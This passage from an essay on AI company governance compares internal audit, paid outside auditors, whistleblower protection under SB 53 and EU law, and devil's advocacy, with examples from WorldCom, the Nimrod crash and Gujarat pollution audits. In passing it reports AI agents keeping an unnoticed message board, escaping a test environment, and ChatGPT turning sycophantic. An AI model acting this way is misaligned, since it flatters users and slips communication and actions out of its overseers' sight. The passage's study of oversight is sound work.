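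In April 2025 the experts had lost a similar argument over GPT-4o. This time they had test results as well as an impression, and other circumstances probably made the decision easier too. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The company had paused some of its training the week before, and its president was due at the White House the next day. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. The published accounts credit OpenAI's researchers and do not mention the committee.

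In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer's safety case had misjudged the danger, but an independent adviser had supported it and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had looked for evidence to support that conclusion. Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" instead. An AI developer could go further and ask a second team to write the case against release.

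### Internal audit that reports to the board

Large companies often separate the people who do risky work from the specialists who monitor it, and employ internal auditors to check both. The auditors report to the board, usually through an audit committee, so the managers they examine can't easily suppress a finding or cut their pay. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposes that AI companies use internal auditors to check their safety practices. He argues that the auditors could find safeguards that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

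An internal auditor at the company that makes the pharmacy assistant could trace 20 past warnings to see who received each one and what they did, without needing to know the right dose for a child. She would find the paediatric pharmacist's report in the queue of unread tickets. At OpenAI, the same exercise in June 2026 might have revealed the agents' message board, if the team that noticed it in May had written something down.

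The best-known success comes from accounting. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, and her team found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The finance chief asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and within weeks the company admitted to a fraud that it first put at $3.8 billion. WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. People remember this case partly because it is unusual, so it is weak evidence of how often internal auditors succeed. But it shows why internal auditors need access to the board, since without it the finance chief might have been able to stop Cooper, however good her evidence was.

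AI companies have made few promises to keep expert challenge independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes audit, was 20%, but a company could have scored 75% in that category by copying the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion.

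A zero means that a framework contains no relevant commitment, though the company may still have internal auditors. Microsoft, for example, has had financial auditors for decades. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored documents rather than practice, and that scoring involves judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, campaigns for stricter risk management. Still, a written commitment is useful because employees and outsiders can notice when a company breaks it.

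Few internal auditors understand how AI models are trained, so they would need to borrow specialists, preferably from outside the team they are auditing. They are also employees, and they are only as independent as the board they report to. If the chief executive controls the board, reporting directly to it does not make them independent of the chief executive.

### Who pays, who chooses and who sees an outside audit

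An outside auditor doesn't work for the chief executive, but usually depends on the company for the contract. The six companies that agreed on dates for the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire one. They will also aim for an independent committee of each board to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

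Because of these gaps, it matters what an auditor would check. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish reviewing whether a company follows its own safety framework from reviewing whether the framework is good enough. A company with weak rules could easily pass a compliance review. Since the median framework scored 18%, such a review would often confirm only that a company had met modest commitments.

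Auditors also need to state how far readers can rely on their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, they get more access to private information and examine the whole company as well as its models. The top level would rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably belong at the lowest level, because METR had to take many answers on trust.

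The main proposals and rules differ mostly in how they restrict the company's choice and who receives the results:

| Arrangement | Status | Limits on the choice of reviewer | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, gaps between jobs in industry and audit | Board and executives in full, regulators in some cases, the public in summary |
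| Homewood and colleagues' middle option | Proposal | A large accounting firm paired with a firm that tests AI models | Key stakeholders get a summary, the public gets the overall result |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Relevant expertise, security and confidentiality rules | The EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Independent, but not defined in detail | A committee of the company's board |

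In all four arrangements, the company normally chooses and pays the reviewer. Suppose each qualified auditor would wrongly pass a faulty model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the company can privately try three auditors and publish only a favourable report, its chance of getting one for a faulty model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even if nobody is corrupt. Requiring the company to disclose every auditor it engages would prevent this.

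Good experimental evidence shows that payment matters too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

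The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central payment and how much from the rechecks. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for AI, because an auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily when no instrument gives the right answer.

Developers could pay into a similar pool, and a public body could assign the auditors. Only a handful of organisations are qualified, so the assignment would not be very random, but no auditor would have to fear losing a client over an unfavourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an urgent search for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron and WorldCom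 scandals.

Governments can also make auditors less independent. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A company that wants to please the White House could therefore choose an auditor with acceptable politics but less expertise.

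The EU Code goes further than the accord on access. Evaluators should be able to examine a model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But a company is exempt if it shows that its model is as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exemption could apply often. The Code's safety chapter also applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains.

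Two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors but leave audits voluntary. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not take work where a financial or other interest would impair their judgement, check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the past year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may help a company that is later sued, which gives companies a reason to buy one, but also to prefer a lenient auditor. The governor has also asked for advice on placing auditors inside developers' offices.

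### Protected escalation

Employees see things that auditors don't ask about. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Whistleblower laws try to protect employees from these consequences.

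SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This protection is narrower than the office of the Governor of California (2025) suggests when it describes the law as protecting whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks.

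The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified for whistleblower protection under SB 53. They designed models rather than managing catastrophic risks, and flattery harms people individually rather than many at once. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but no law clearly forbade the update. OpenAI's incident responders would have a better claim under SB 53, since agents that break out of their test environment are closer to the risks it addresses.

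Because the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, employees can also report a developer for breaking its own framework. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and made it weaker than its *Preparedness Framework*. If so, employees might have less protection when they report a breach of the stronger document.

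SB 53 punishes retaliation and also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The monthly updates would make it harder for a warning to disappear like the one from late May 2026 at OpenAI, but a quarterly summary is too slow for an escape already under way.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers may also go straight to a regulator. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But the report must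 still concern a breach of EU law, so someone who only thinks that a model feels wrong has no clear protection there either.

Neither law obliges a manager to act on a warning. Both help mainly once the employee and the company are in a dispute, which may take a lawyer and a long time to resolve. Most experts who have doubts about a model would rather have someone consider their objection before the launch than become whistleblowers.

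### Organised dissent

Some organisations try to guarantee an objection by appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a proposal whatever they think of it. Schwenk (1990) pooled the results of laboratory experiments on this practice in *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*. People made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. A more elaborate technique, in which someone builds a full counter-plan on opposite assumptions, did not show the same clear advantage over the recommendation alone.

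A sincere dissenter seems to work even better than an assigned one. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which that person played devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the role, which differed in what the others knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In another experiment that Nemeth and colleagues published the same year, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for what they already believed, which may explain the difference.

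These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a critic who sincerely disagreed. An appointed critic is useful when nobody disagrees, but is a poor substitute for real dissent. The experiments also used artificial tasks and participants whose careers were not at stake. Dissent is riskier in a company, and an appointed role can protect someone who has private doubts.

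Several of OpenAI's testers already had doubts in April 2025, so the company did not need to appoint a critic. It could have asked the most worried tester to choose ten troubling conversations and present them at the launch meeting. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is assigned to criticise, but it presumably writes what it believes. Such a team's objections can become routine if everyone expects them and then approves the report anyway, so a company should record which objections changed something.

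### The case against more layers

All these designs add people, which can leave nobody feeling responsible. Musk makes a version of this argument against separate safety departments. The effect could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer entirely. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of faults together miss only 4%, but if each relaxes because of the other and misses 45%, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer. The best defence is to make each reviewer responsible, by name, for a different question. One might be responsible for the test results and another for whether the model tested is the one going on sale.

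Extra layers of review also take time. Five week-long reviews, run one after another, would take longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its planned successor. They also delay sound releases, including those that fix a dangerous fault. When ChatGPT became sycophantic, OpenAI was right to restore the older version without waiting for a full set of reviews. Companies can shorten the delay by running reviews at the same time, setting deadlines and quickly approving fixes that only undo a change. Some delay will remain, even for harmless updates that gain nothing from it.

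The danger that review becomes a ritual is harder to remove, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Planted faults are the best test of whether a layer of review still works. If a layer has found no faults in two years, not even planted ones, the company should change or abolish it, even though that may look bad to outsiders.

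In *When Experts Become Liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016) found that, when uncertainty was high, small American banks with a larger share of bankers on their boards were more likely to fail. They suggest that experts can become set in their ways and overconfident, and that board members with the same background challenge each other less. AI companies also face high uncertainty, so a committee made up entirely of machine-learning researchers could have the same problem.

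The study was observational, and banks heading for trouble might have recruited more bankers, although the researchers tried to account for other explanations. It also concerned directors who run a bank together, not reviewers who check a particular piece of work. The finding is a reason not to fill every seat with the same kind of expert, though a board with no bankers would hardly be safer. A committee that decides on the pharmacy assistant needs somebody who understands how the model was trained, a pharmacist, and perhaps a director who knows neither field and will keep asking basic questions, such as why the doses are in a particular unit.
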